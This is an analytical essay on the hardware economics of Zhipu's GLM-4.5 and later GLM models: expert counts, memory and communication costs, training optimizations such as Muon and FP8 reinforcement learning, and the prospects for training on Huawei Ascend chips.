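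A smaller total size can also help a busy server generate text faster. Each token uses eight experts in each layer, but tokens from different users need different experts, and the chips have to read every expert in use from memory. With 32 users and tokens spread evenly across experts, GLM-4.5 uses about 81 percent of its experts at each step and reads about 290 gigabytes of weights. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 64 percent of its experts but reads about 430 gigabytes. Eight H20s can read 32 terabytes per second, so reading the weights for each step takes at least 9 milliseconds for GLM-4.5 and almost 14 for DeepSeek-V3.

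### The chief executive's remark about eight H20s

When Zhipu released GLM-4.5, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, told CNBC that the model needs only eight H20s, according to eWeek's *China's New AI Model GLM-4.5 Undercuts DeepSeek on Price and Efficiency* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup Z.ai releases cost-efficient GLM-4.5 reasoning model* (2025) also cites CNBC but words the claim more carefully, saying that the model can run on eight H20s.

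The memory figures make this claim about serving credible, and Zhipu's *GLM-4.5* model card supports it, although the card's serving configurations do not include the H20. In FP8, the card recommends eight H100s (640 gigabytes of memory in total) or four H200s (564 gigabytes) for up to eight requests at a time. For full-length conversations, it recommends twice as many chips. Eight H20s have more memory than the basic configurations but less than the doubled ones. By the cache estimate above, the weights and eight full-length conversations would take about 555 gigabytes, so eight H20s might be enough for those as well.

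One working copy of the model needs at least eight H20s. A company with many customers needs many such servers, and it is unclear from Zhang's remark how many Zhipu had.

The remark also doesn't show that Zhipu could train GLM-4.5 on so little hardware. Training takes 5.7 terabytes of memory, more than seven times what the server has. Even with enough memory, eight H20s at 40 percent of their peak would take almost 300 years to pretrain the model. The model card lists 16 H20s even for LoRA, a less demanding kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them.

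eWeek also reports that Zhang told CNBC his company had enough computing power and did not need to buy more chips. SiliconANGLE doesn't mention this, and eWeek paraphrases it without quoting him, so it is less certain than the remark about eight H20s. Zhang also declined to disclose the training cost. Zhipu had little prospect of a licence for more H20s, and a chief executive preparing a share offering would hardly want to say that his company needed chips it could not buy. Zhipu may well have had enough for its plans that summer, but Zixuan Li's remark the following month about Meta's larger supply of GPUs suggests that it could have used more.

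GLM-4.5's smaller size explains only part of its low price. Zhipu planned to charge 28 cents per million tokens of output, while DeepSeek charged $2.19, about eight times as much, for R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3. SiliconANGLE named GLM-4.5's small size as one of the main reasons for its low cost, but the model does only about an eighth less arithmetic per token than R1 and takes about half the memory. Most of the price difference probably reflects profit margins and Zhipu's wish to attract customers.

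### What experts cost in communication

When a model's experts are spread over many chips, the chips have to exchange data at every MoE layer. *Communicate the Change* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) describes two exchanges. In the dispatch step, the chip that handles a token sends the token's vector to the chips that hold its chosen experts. In the combine step, those chips send their results back to the first chip, which adds them up. The first chip needs the sum before it can start the next layer, so a delay in either step holds up the token.

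The traffic between servers, in bytes per token, is

2 × *b* × *d* × *L* × *m*

where *b* is the number of bytes per number, *d* the length of the token's vector, *L* the number of MoE layers, and *m* the average number of other servers to which each token's vector has to travel. The 2 stands for the two exchanges. The table assumes 16-bit numbers and a group of four servers in which every token reaches the other three.

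| Model | Vector length | MoE layers | Exchanges per token | Traffic between servers per token (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4,096 | 45 | 90 | 2.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 5,120 | 89 | 178 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 58 | 116 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 7,168 | 60 | 120 | 5.2 |

With the same arrangement of servers, GLM-4.5 sends about 10 percent more data per token than DeepSeek-V3, even though it is half the size, because it has many more layers, which more than offset its shorter vectors. It also makes 178 exchanges, each with a small start-up delay regardless of how much data it carries.

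The number of experts affects *m*, although it does not appear in the formula. A model with more experts needs more memory, so engineers have to spread each layer over more chips, and more tokens have to leave their server. GLM-4.5's small total size can help here. The Kimi Team trained Kimi K2 on H800s, with each copy of the model divided among 256 of them. They split the layers into 16 stages and spread the experts of each stage over 16 chips, or two servers. The weights and gradients of one copy took about 6 terabytes, or 24 gigabytes per chip.

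By the same recipe, GLM-4.5 would take about 2.1 terabytes. Zhipu could have used 16 stages of eight chips each, with about 17 gigabytes per chip, and kept all the experts of a layer in one server. The exchanges would use only NVLink, which carries 200 gigabytes per second in each direction on an H800 and 450 on an H20, compared with 50 for a typical 400-gigabit-per-second network connection. Kimi K2 would take 49 gigabytes per chip in this arrangement, leaving little of an H800's 80 gigabytes for intermediate results. Zhipu has not disclosed whether it arranged its chips this way.

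Exchanging data between servers can slow training considerably. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), communication took about as long as computation when DeepSeek spread the experts over several servers of H800s. If the chips had waited for each exchange, they would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek avoided nearly all of this delay with a training schedule called DualPipe, in which chips process one batch of text while the data of another is in transit. However, it had to reserve part of each chip's processing units for communication.

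DualPipe also takes more memory, because it requires two copies of the parameters and gradients. The Kimi Team rejected it because they considered this too demanding for a model with a trillion parameters. They used a different schedule and spread the experts over as few chips as they could. Even so, they had to move some intermediate results to the servers' ordinary memory and recalculate others. A larger model can therefore need some extra computation to save memory, even if it activates no more parameters per token.

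Whether a chip can hide the exchanges depends on how fast its arithmetic is relative to its links. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a later DeepSeek model, estimates this from the work done per byte sent. For a token's vector of length *h* and an expert of internal width *d*, the expert does 6*hd* operations while the chips send 3*h* bytes. Each number in the vector takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back. The expert therefore does 2*d* operations for each byte sent.

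GLM-4.5's experts have a width of 1,536, so they do 3,072 operations for each byte exchanged over the network. At that ratio, a network connection of 50 gigabytes per second can keep up with a chip that does 154 trillion operations per second. The H20 peaks at 148 trillion, so its calculations take long enough to cover the exchanges. An H800 at 40 percent of its peak does almost 400 trillion and would have to wait for data. The estimate is pessimistic because it leaves out the attention calculations, which also give data time to arrive. It also counts a separate transfer for every expert, even when several are on the same server.

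The H800 and the H20, which Nvidia made to comply with US rules, therefore suit different models. The H800's slower links make it harder to train a very sparse model with widely spread experts, while the H20's balance of arithmetic, links and memory suits sparse models well. Zhipu has not said which chip it used, so it is unclear whether it designed GLM-4.5 around either.

Communication also slows serving. Liu and colleagues cite measurements of DeepSeek-V3 on 128 H100s in which communication took about 60 percent of the time per layer, and 32 percent after engineers overlapped it with computation. Zhao and colleagues calculated a theoretical limit of 67 tokens per second for each user when DeepSeek-V3's experts are spread over a network of 400 gigabits per second. By the same method, the limit for GLM-4.5 is about 61, because it has more layers. However, an operator can avoid the network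 by keeping GLM-4.5 on one server, which is impossible for Kimi K2 on H20s in FP8.

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains another drawback of very sparse models. As the number of experts grows, each one receives fewer tokens at a time. The average expert receives 50 of every 1,000 tokens in GLM-4.5 and only 21 in Kimi K2. Chips handle many small multiplications less efficiently than a few large ones, so beyond some point, reducing the arithmetic further no longer saves time.

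### Zhipu's stated reasons

The *GLM-4.5* paper says Zhipu adopted an MoE architecture because it "improves the computational efficiency of both training and inference". This short explanation does not mention export controls or a shortage of chips. GLM-4.5 was the first MoE model in Zhipu's GLM series, although some of the same researchers had built the much sparser WuDao 2.0 in 2021.

The team gave GLM-4.5 fewer experts, shorter vectors and more layers than DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 because it had found that deeper models reasoned better. GLM-4.5 has 92 layers, not counting the extra one that predicts a token ahead, while the other two models have 61 each. The paper gives no figures comparing deeper and shallower models, so outsiders can't tell how much the added depth helped.

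The explanation is plausible, because adding layers is a poor way to save chip time. A chip must finish one layer before starting the next, and each additional MoE layer adds two exchanges of data between chips. A team that cared only about communication would have built a shallower model. But the paper explains the model's shape more than its total size. Zhipu could have combined 92 layers with 320 experts, and it does not say why it stopped at 160.

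Zhipu changed course with the next generation. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) reports that the company raised the number of experts to 256 and cut the number of layers to 80, this time expressly to reduce communication between experts. GLM-5 activates 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters, or 5.4 percent, almost the same share as DeepSeek-V3. In FP8, its weights would leave only 24 gigabytes of memory free on a server with eight H20s, too little for practical use.

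Other Chinese developers also moved to larger models. Fortune (2026) reported in April that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model that has 2.8 trillion and activates 104 billion of them, or 3.7 percent. Even at 4 bits each, Kimi K3's weights would take 1.4 terabytes, nearly twice the memory of the H20 server that could hold GLM-4.5 with memory left over.

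## Which other choices in GLM-4.5 save chip time?

Several of Zhipu's other choices reduce the chip time or memory that GLM-4.5 needs, including its optimizer, the short texts it was trained on and 8-bit arithmetic in reinforcement learning. But Zhipu also used a lot of compute on data, extra attention heads and very long answers. The *GLM-4.5* paper describes these choices but gives almost no figures for the savings, so outsiders have to estimate them from the model's dimensions and other groups' experiments.

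### The Muon optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. The usual one, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and scales each parameter's change separately. Zhipu used Muon for nearly all of GLM-4.5. Muon keeps only the first average and treats the averages for a whole weight matrix as a matrix *M*, which it changes as follows:

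*M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ → *UV*ᵀ

Here *U* and *V* contain the directions of the change to the matrix, and Σ contains their strengths. Dropping Σ makes all directions equally strong, so a few cannot dominate each change. The exact calculation is slow, so Muon approximates it with several rounds of matrix multiplication (five in GLM-4.5).

Dropping the second average saves 4 of the usual 16 bytes per parameter. For GLM-4.5, that lowers the memory for training from 5.7 to about 4.3 terabytes.

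Muon can also reach the same prediction error with less text. Zhipu observed faster convergence but published no comparison with AdamW, and other researchers disagree about the size of the gain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) argues that many claims of a twofold speed-up rest on a badly tuned AdamW. In the paper's tests against a well-tuned AdamW, Muon's advantage fell from 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), also reports a gain of about 10 percent at that size. But in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), the advantage stayed around 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion parameters when settings were properly adjusted for each size. If either figure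 holds for a model as large as GLM-4.5, AdamW would have needed about 25 trillion tokens (at 1.1 times) or 32 trillion (at 1.4 times) instead of 23 trillion.

Muon also works well with large batches, which may have been just as useful. Zhipu raised the batch size from 16 million to 64 million tokens over the first 500 billion tokens of training and kept it there. With larger batches, chips average their gradients less often and pipeline stages spend less time idle. If Zhipu had trained on 9,600 H20s, with each copy of the model divided into 16 stages of eight chips, the chips would have been idle 22 percent of the time with batches of 16 million tokens and 7 percent with 64 million, by the formula used for GLM-130B. On 1,400 H800s, the idle share would have fallen only from 4 to 1 percent, so large batches help most when a company has to use many slow chips.

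In the GLM-130B tests, batches of about 25 million tokens harmed convergence. The closest independent test of Muon at GLM-4.5's batch size is *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), by Khona, Vavre and other Nvidia engineers. They trained MoE models with up to 72 billion total parameters and found that Muon maintained quality with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while quality fell with AdamW. Their largest model reached a lower prediction error with Muon and batches of 50 million tokens than with AdamW and batches of 25 million. The Muon version scored better on coding but worse on mathematics.

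Muon does more arithmetic than AdamW. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that, for small language models on a single accelerator, Muon's optimizer step took more than half of the training time. AdamW therefore gave better results in the same amount of time, even though the models learned more from the same data with Muon. However, Muon's extra work per batch stays the same as batches grow, and GLM-4.5's batches were enormous. I estimate from the sizes of GLM-4.5's matrices that this extra work was about 0.1 percent of the training arithmetic. The actual overhead is somewhat higher because Muon needs whole matrices, which large training runs usually split among chips.

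### Attention heads that share keys and values

In each attention head, a token produces a query, a key and a value. The model compares the newest token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to decide how much of each value to use. It therefore has to store all the earlier keys and values, which make up the key-value cache, but not the queries. GLM-4.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which 96 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. For each token, the cache holds

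2 × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 93 layers ≈ 190,000 numbers

At 16 bits, GLM-4.5's cache of keys and values takes 0.38 megabytes per token, compared with 4.6 megabytes if every query head had its own keys and values. At 8 bits, the cache for a conversation of 131,072 tokens takes 25 gigabytes, but it would take 300 if every query head had its own. The server with eight H20s would then have room for only one such conversation instead of sixteen. The chips also have to read the cache for every new token, so a smaller cache speeds up long answers.

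Sharing keys and values saves arithmetic in training too, because the model needs fewer parameters to produce them. With 96 sets, GLM-4.5 would activate nearly 11 billion more parameters per token, a third more than it does.

The paper lists the number of attention heads but doesn't discuss the saving. Grouped-query attention was already common, and all the models that Khona and colleagues trained use it. DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache is less than a fifth the size of GLM-4.5's per token, so Zhipu did not choose the most memory-efficient design available.

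### Short texts for most of pretraining

Zhipu trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens for the first 22 trillion tokens and moved to longer ones only in mid-training. Attention takes more compute per token in longer sequences, so starting with sequences of 32,768 tokens would have increased pretraining compute by about 80 percent.

Starting with sequences of 4,096 tokens probably saves the most chip time, but it is hardly a response to a chip shortage. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 also started at that length, and most web pages are short enough that longer sequences would add little. The GLM-4.5 Team discusses cutting longer documents only as a useful way to vary the data, and does not estimate the compute saved.

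### Drafting several tokens at once

A language model normally runs once for each token it generates, and the chips must read its weights from memory each time. GLM-4.5 has an extra layer that can draft the next few tokens with little computation. The main model then checks the draft in one run and keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. This saves time when reading memory is the bottleneck, but the arithmetic for rejected tokens is wasted. Training the layer also adds roughly 3 percent to the compute needed for pretraining.

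Zhipu says the layer is meant to speed up generation but doesn't report by how much. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested drafting on several models, including GLM-4.5-Air with its own drafting layer. Every method they tried sped up generation, but the gain shrank as a server handled more requests at once. With one method on a small Llama model, for example, the speed-up fell from 1.73 times for a single request to 1.21 times for 128.

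GLM-4.5 may also have lost some of the benefit because it has only one such layer. The *GLM-5* paper explains that a layer trained to predict one extra token is less accurate when it drafts a second.

### Faster answers in reinforcement learning

Generating answers takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) found that it took over 70 percent of the time once answers could exceed 8,000 tokens.

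Zhipu converted the BF16 training weights to FP8 after each adjustment, so the chips had less to read when generating the next answers and more room for the cache. The GLM-4.5 Team doesn't give a figure for the gain in throughput. These are some measurements on other models:

| Source | Model | Gain in generation speed from FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama-Nemotron* | Nvidia reasoning model | 1.4×, or 1.8× with the use of freed memory |
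| Qiu and colleagues | Dense, 8 billion parameters | 10–20% |
| Qiu and colleagues | MoE, 30 billion parameters | 30–50% |
| Xi and colleagues | Dense, 32 billion parameters | up to 33% |

The first row comes from *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) and the next two from Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FP8-RL*.

Mixing the formats is risky because the model that generates the answers then differs slightly from the one being trained. In an MoE model, a small rounding error can send a token to different experts. When Qiu and colleagues combined BF16 training with FP8 generation on the 30-billion-parameter model, one run crashed after about 700 steps, while a run that used FP8 for both did not. Xi and colleagues saw accuracy collapse within 20 steps when they allowed answers of 16,000 tokens. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that the mismatch grows with the size of an MoE model.

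GLM-4.5 is much larger than the models in these failed runs, and its answers were up to four times as long, yet Zhipu reports no such collapse. THUDM's *v0.1.0*, a post on the first numbered version of Slime, describes a correction that weights each token by how likely it is in the BF16 model compared with the FP8 one, up to a limit. But Qiu and colleagues used the same kind of correction in the run that crashed, so it does not reliably prevent a collapse. That version of Slime came out after GLM-4.5, so it is unclear whether Zhipu used the correction for the model. Slime's documentation, THUDM's *Low Precision Training*, now describes training in FP8 as well, and reports that it is more stable.

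The same post gives the only figure from Zhipu's side for GLM-4.5's generation speed in reinforcement learning. FP8, drafting and the DeepEP communication library together raised the speed for a single answer from less than 10 tokens per second to between 60 and 70. At the higher speed, a 64,000-token answer takes 15 to 18 minutes instead of almost two hours. The developers don't report how much each of the three contributed. In Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), drafting alone made generation 1.46 times as fast during reinforcement learning, mostly by shortening the slowest answers.

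### Shared and separate chips

The slowest answers can leave most of a cluster idle, and Zhipu limited this in two ways. For mathematics and other reasoning tasks, the same chips generated a batch of answers and then trained on it, so neither job had to wait for chips reserved for the other. Agent tasks, in which the model works with tools such as a web browser or a code repository, vary greatly in length and often leave the model waiting for a tool, so a single slow task could hold up the entire cluster. For these tasks, Zhipu divided the chips into two groups, one that generated answers continuously and one that trained on the answers already finished.

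Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, derive upper limits on the time per round of training. With *N* answers, *K* processors, an average time *g* to generate an answer and *t* to train on it, and a longest answer that takes time *L*, the limits are

shared chips: (*N*/*K*)(*g* + *t*) + *L*

separate chips: (*N*/*K*)(*g* + *t*) + *L*/(*a* + 1)

where *a* is the number of updates by which an answer may lag behind the newest model. If the first term is 20 minutes and the longest answer takes 16, the limit falls from 36 minutes to 28 with *a* = 1. The price is that the model learns from slightly outdated answers.

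Lu and colleagues split the same number of GPUs into separate groups and measured speed-ups of up to 2.72 times on agent tasks, 1.81 times on software engineering and 2.24 times on reasoning, though Zhipu considered shared chips more effective for reasoning. A third option is to share the chips but start training once enough answers are ready, pausing the unfinished ones. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that this was roughly twice as fast as waiting for every answer and used fewer GPUs than separate groups. So Zhipu could perhaps have saved more chip time on reasoning. It reports that its arrangement greatly reduced idle time but doesn't give figures.

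THUDM also advises against using more chips than necessary. Extra chips cannot make the longest answer finish sooner, so a team with 512 GPUs should run two experiments at once if 256 have enough memory for the cache. This advice would suit a company that felt it had too few GPUs for experiments, but it makes sense for anyone.

### Restarting from a trained model's answers

Zhipu began reinforcement learning with a model fine-tuned on a small set of example answers. For agent tasks, it trained this model until progress slowed, then had the model generate new answers. Zhipu used these answers in place of the original examples to fine-tune a better starting model, then resumed reinforcement learning on harder tasks. The GLM-4.5 Team calls this process iterative distillation.

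This method saves chip time because training a model to copy good answers takes much less computation than having it discover them. Fine-tuning also doesn't require the model to generate new answers during training. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task and learns from how each attempt's score differs from the average. If every attempt fails, it learns nothing and the chip time is wasted. A better starting model succeeds more often, so more of its attempts at hard tasks are useful. Zhipu says it adopted the method because agent training was slow, but doesn't report how many hours it saved.

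In fine-tuning, the team found that dropping the half of the prompts with the shortest answers improved results in mathematics and science by 2 to 4 percent.

### Where Zhipu spent compute

Not all of Zhipu's choices reduced the chip time needed for training. It used 23 trillion training tokens, almost 50 percent more than Moonshot used for Kimi K2. A common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of training compute is about 20 tokens per parameter, which would be only 2.1 trillion tokens for a dense model of roughly GLM-4.5's quality, with 107 billion parameters. Training a small model for longer can still save chip time overall if many people use it, because each answer takes less compute to generate.

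The attention heads are harder to explain as a saving. A conventional design with vectors of 5,120 numbers and heads of 128 would have 40 query heads. GLM-4.5 has 96, which Zhipu describes as 2.5 times as many. The extra heads did not lower the training loss (the prediction error), but Zhipu kept them because they consistently improved results on reasoning tests. They account for about a quarter of the pretraining compute, but because they share keys and values, they don't enlarge the cache.

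The table compares these choices with plausible alternatives, assuming H800s running at 40 percent of their peak speed. Under that assumption, pretraining took about 3.8 million chip-hours, including the computation for attention.

| Choice in GLM-4.5 | Alternative | Effect on pretraining (million H800-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences of 4,096 tokens | 32,768 tokens | saves 3.0 |
| Muon | AdamW | saves 0.4–1.5 |
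| 8 sets of keys and values | 96 sets | saves 1.0 |
| 96 query heads | 40 query heads | costs 1.0 |
| 23 trillion tokens | 15.5 trillion tokens | costs 1.2 |

The extra heads alone may have used up everything that Muon saved.

Zhipu also rejected a common way to save compute in reinforcement learning, starting with a low limit on answer length and raising it in stages. It allowed 64,000 tokens from the beginning. In tests on a smaller model, stages with shorter limits made the model lose its ability to reason at length, which it never fully recovered. For the final stage of reasoning training, Zhipu chose problems that the model failed in eight attempts but solved at least once in 512. Finding such problems requires generating a great many answers before any training on them begins.

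## Can Zhipu train its models on Chinese accelerators?

Zhipu can train small models on Chinese accelerators, and by its own account it did so with GLM-Image, an image generator it released in January 2026. It has not said that it trained any of its large language models on them. Huawei has trained a model twice the size of GLM-4.5 on its own chips, and other Chinese companies have since reported similar runs. Since the chips can train models of that size, Zhipu's main obstacles are getting enough chips and doing the engineering work.

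### GLM-Image

Zhipu's *GLM-Image* model card describes a model with two parts. The first, with 9 billion parameters, works like a language model and lays out the picture one token at a time. It produces about 256 tokens as a compact sketch, then 1,000 to 4,000 for the full image. The second, a 7-billion-parameter decoder, turns these tokens into a finished picture by diffusion, which means removing noise from a random pattern in many small steps.

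Zhipu said it had trained the model entirely on Ascend chips, using Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers and MindSpore framework, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip* (2026). Each server holds eight Ascend 910B chips. *Refining Words in Pictures*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Zhipu presented the release as proof that developers can build competitive models without Nvidia or AMD chips.

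The most detailed account comes from Huawei's side. MindSpore's *智谱联合昇腾+昇思，开源首个自主创新算力底座训练的多模态SOTA模型* (2026) claims that Zhipu trained GLM-Image entirely on Chinese hardware, but its description of the work on Atlas servers mentions only the 9-billion-parameter part. The diffusion decoder was probably trained on them too, because the page also describes a Huawei routine that keeps the training error of diffusion models steady late in training.

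According to the page, the engineers sped up training in three ways. The ordinary processors in a server send the accelerators instructions for each operator, and a single thread could not send them as fast as the accelerators carried them out. Splitting this work into overlapping stages raised training speed by 20 percent. Running communication and calculation at the same time raised it by 10 percent, and fused operators made some of the communication 15 percent more efficient. Since MindSpore gives no absolute speed, these gains don't show how close the chips came to their peak. Neither company has disclosed the size of the cluster, the training time or the cost.

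Zhipu started the 9-billion-parameter part from GLM-4-9B-0414, a language model it had released in April 2025, and added image tokens to the vocabulary. The model card doesn't name the chips that trained this starting model, and MindSpore's page doesn't mention the model at all. Zhipu most likely used Nvidia GPUs, since it announced the Ascend training of GLM-Image prominently and would probably have done the same for an earlier model.

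The starting model probably accounts for most of the compute. Zhipu pretrained the original GLM-4-9B of 2024 on about 10 trillion tokens, which took

6 × 9 billion × 10 trillion = 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP

If the April 2025 version was trained on at least 10 trillion tokens, the later training on Ascend would have had to cover more than that to account for most of the total, which is unlikely for an image generator. The claim of fully domestic training is therefore credible for the work that turned a language model into an image generator, but probably not for the language model itself. Starting from finished weights is also easier than pretraining, because the model has already passed the early stage in which many runs fail.

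GLM-Image performed well, which suggests that the chips calculated correctly. On CVTG-2K, a test of writing text in images, it got 91 percent of words right, more than any other model in Zhipu's comparison. It did less well on general image quality. On DPG-Bench, which tests how well a picture matches a detailed description, it scored 84.8 percent, against 88.3 percent for Alibaba's Qwen-Image.

The code examples on GLM-Image's model card run on Nvidia's CUDA, although Zhipu says it trained the model on Ascend. The hardware on a model card may therefore not match the training hardware, so the Nvidia configurations on GLM-4.5's card are weak evidence of what Zhipu used to train that model.

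### What gets harder at GLM-4.5's scale

At 16 bytes per parameter, training both parts of GLM-Image takes 256 gigabytes of memory, half of what one Atlas server with 64-gigabyte chips has. GLM-4.5 takes 4.3 terabytes even with the Muon optimizer, so each copy of the model needs at least nine such servers, not counting the memory for intermediate results. The difference in compute is probably larger. If Zhipu trained the 9-billion-parameter part of GLM-Image on 1 trillion tokens, the training took about a week on 1,000 chips running at 30 percent of their peak. Zhipu would have had to train that part on 81 trillion tokens to match the compute of GLM-4.5's pretraining.

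Failures increase in proportion to the number of chips. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or one for every 51,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run on 256 chips would stop about every eight days, a run on 6,000 chips every eight and a half hours, and a run on 50,000 chips every hour. If each stop wastes 15 minutes, the 6,000-chip run would lose 3 percent of its time and the 50,000-chip run a quarter. Zhipu has not published a failure rate for its Chinese chips, so it is unclear whether they fail more or less often than Meta's H100s.

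The links between servers matter much more for GLM-4.5 than for GLM-Image. A copy of GLM-Image fits inside one server, whereas a large MoE model often has to exchange tokens between servers in every layer. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), the most detailed public account of training a very large model on Ascend chips, describes how Huawei's Pangu Team handled this traffic. The team's model has 718 billion parameters and activates 39 billion per token.

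Usually, each chip sends a token directly to the chips that hold that token's experts, even if they are in other servers. Huawei's engineers split this exchange into two steps. Chips in the same position in different servers first share all their tokens, and each server then distributes the ones it needs over its faster internal links. This sends some unnecessary data between servers but reduces the total traffic between them, and both steps can overlap with calculation.

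The engineers also had to save memory by recalculating some intermediate results and moving others to the servers' ordinary memory. They didn't need these measures for the smaller 72-billion-parameter model described in *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025). Uneven use of the experts caused a further delay, because all chips had to wait for the busiest one. The Pangu Team's software predicts which experts will be used most and moves them between chips to even out the load.

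Operator coverage, meaning whether a chip's software has a fast version of every operation a model uses, becomes a problem whenever a developer changes the architecture. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) explains that Ascend chips are strong at multiplying matrices but weaker at vector operations. Vector operations include the element-wise operators that slowed GLM-130B's code on one platform in 2022. GLM-5 added a harder case, a form of attention that selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens and ignores the rest. Training such a model on a new chip requires fast operators for both this selection and the gradients.

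A new operator must also give consistent results. In reinforcement learning for *GLM-5*, Zhipu found that some fast operators for choosing the 2,048 tokens could make different choices for the same input. The model that generated answers then no longer matched the model in training, and performance collapsed after a few steps. A slower operator that always made the same choice solved the problem. A team that moves to another chip has to check many operators for this kind of consistency.

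### How fast Ascend chips train a large model

The Pangu Team simulated about 10,000 possible designs for the Ascend 910B before choosing one. It then improved the training software, with these results:

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend chips | about 4,000 | about 6,000 |
| Share of peak speed | 18.9% | 30.0% |
| Tokens per second | 0.61 million | 1.46 million |
| Tokens per second per chip | about 150 | about 240 |

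DeepSeek-V3 is a useful comparison because it is almost the same size. Based on DeepSeek's published chip-hours, each of its H800s processed about 1,540 tokens per second, roughly six times as many as a 910B, although the H800's peak speed is only three times as high. DeepSeek's use of FP8 explains part of the remaining gap, and Huawei may have slowed its training by using longer texts.

At Huawei's speed, adjusted for GLM-4.5's smaller number of activated parameters, pretraining GLM-4.5 would take about 150 days on 6,000 chips. Finishing in 90 days would take 10,000 chips. The simple compute formula and the 30 percent figure give a much lower estimate of 5,900, probably because the formula leaves out arithmetic that Huawei's figure includes, such as attention. To finish in 90 days on 10,000 chips, Zhipu would also have had to use them as efficiently as Huawei, which makes them. At the speed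 Huawei reached before tuning, the 90-day run would take about 16,000 chips.

GLM-4.5's shape would have made it harder to train on Ascend chips. Huawei found that these chips are fast at arithmetic relative to their links and memory bandwidth, which suits models with long vectors and few layers. Pangu Ultra MoE has 61 layers and vectors of 7,680 numbers. In the simulations, the same design with 66 layers trained almost 15 percent more slowly, and the added arithmetic explains only about half of that. GLM-4.5 has 92 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. Zhipu evidently did not design it around Ascend, though it could still have trained it there more slowly.

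### GLM-5 and the models after it

Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026 after training it on 28.5 trillion tokens. The model has 40 billion activated parameters, so by the simple formula its training took 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1.5 times as much as GLM-4.5's. GLM-5 is nearly the same size as Pangu Ultra MoE, so Huawei's training speed for that model applies almost directly. Training GLM-5 in 90 days would take about 15,000 Ascend 910Bs at that speed, or 2,600 H800s at DeepSeek's.

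Zhipu does not name the training chips in the training sections of the *GLM-5* paper. It calls them "GPUs", but it also uses that word for Chinese chips, including Huawei's. The paper's section on adapting GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip families covers only serving the finished model, including the use of 4-bit weights and ways to speed up generation.

Other details suggest that Zhipu used Nvidia chips for at least part of the work. During reinforcement learning, it generated answers in FP8, which the Ascend 910B and 910C don't support in hardware. One of the unreliable operators it tried for selecting tokens was written for Nvidia's CUDA. Both details concern reinforcement learning, so Zhipu could have used different chips for pretraining.

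The architecture is harder to interpret. GLM-5 has fewer layers than GLM-4.5, 256 experts and a compressed attention cache. These features make it more like Huawei's design for Ascend, but also more like DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on H800s. Zhipu says that DeepSeek chose its number of attention heads to suit the H800 and that this number is wrong for other hardware. Zhipu therefore cut the number of heads by a third and made each one larger, which reduces the computation needed to generate text but leaves training computation unchanged. So Zhipu was considering chips other than the H800, at least for serving.

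The later models have not settled the question.

| Model | Released | What Zhipu says about Chinese chips | Training chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Image | January 2026 | Trained on Ascend | Ascend, except perhaps for the starting model |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Adapted to seven chip families | Not named |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | Served on more than 100,000 chips | Not named |
| GLM-5.4 | November 2026 | No known statement about training | Not named |

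There is also no known public statement about which chips were used to train GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3-Flash has 300 billion parameters, about as many as GLM-4.5, and would be a natural first language model to train on Chinese hardware. But Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips* quotes Zhipu as claiming only that Chinese chips can handle inference for frontier models.

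Zhipu based GLM-5.4 on GLM-5, as Mynavi News reported. If Zhipu also reused GLM-5's weights, GLM-5.4 raises the same problem as GLM-Image. Most of the compute would have come from whatever hardware pretrained GLM-5, even if Zhipu did all the new training on Chinese chips.

Adapting a finished model to a chip takes much less work than training on it. Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* describes "Day 0" adaptation, in which a model runs on a chip from the day of its release. More than ten chipmakers did this in November 2026 for a small model from SenseTime, another Chinese developer. Chi and Xu report that FlagOS, a shared software system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, can adapt new models to 12 chips within a day. A long list of supported chips is therefore weak evidence of which chips a company used to train its model.

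### The one-gigawatt data centre

TechNode, citing Bloomberg, reported in July 2026 that Zhipu plans to use its new one-gigawatt data centre, built with Chinese chips, to train and develop its frontier models. Part of the site was already running, but TechNode doesn't say how much, which company made the chips or whether Zhipu had trained anything there.

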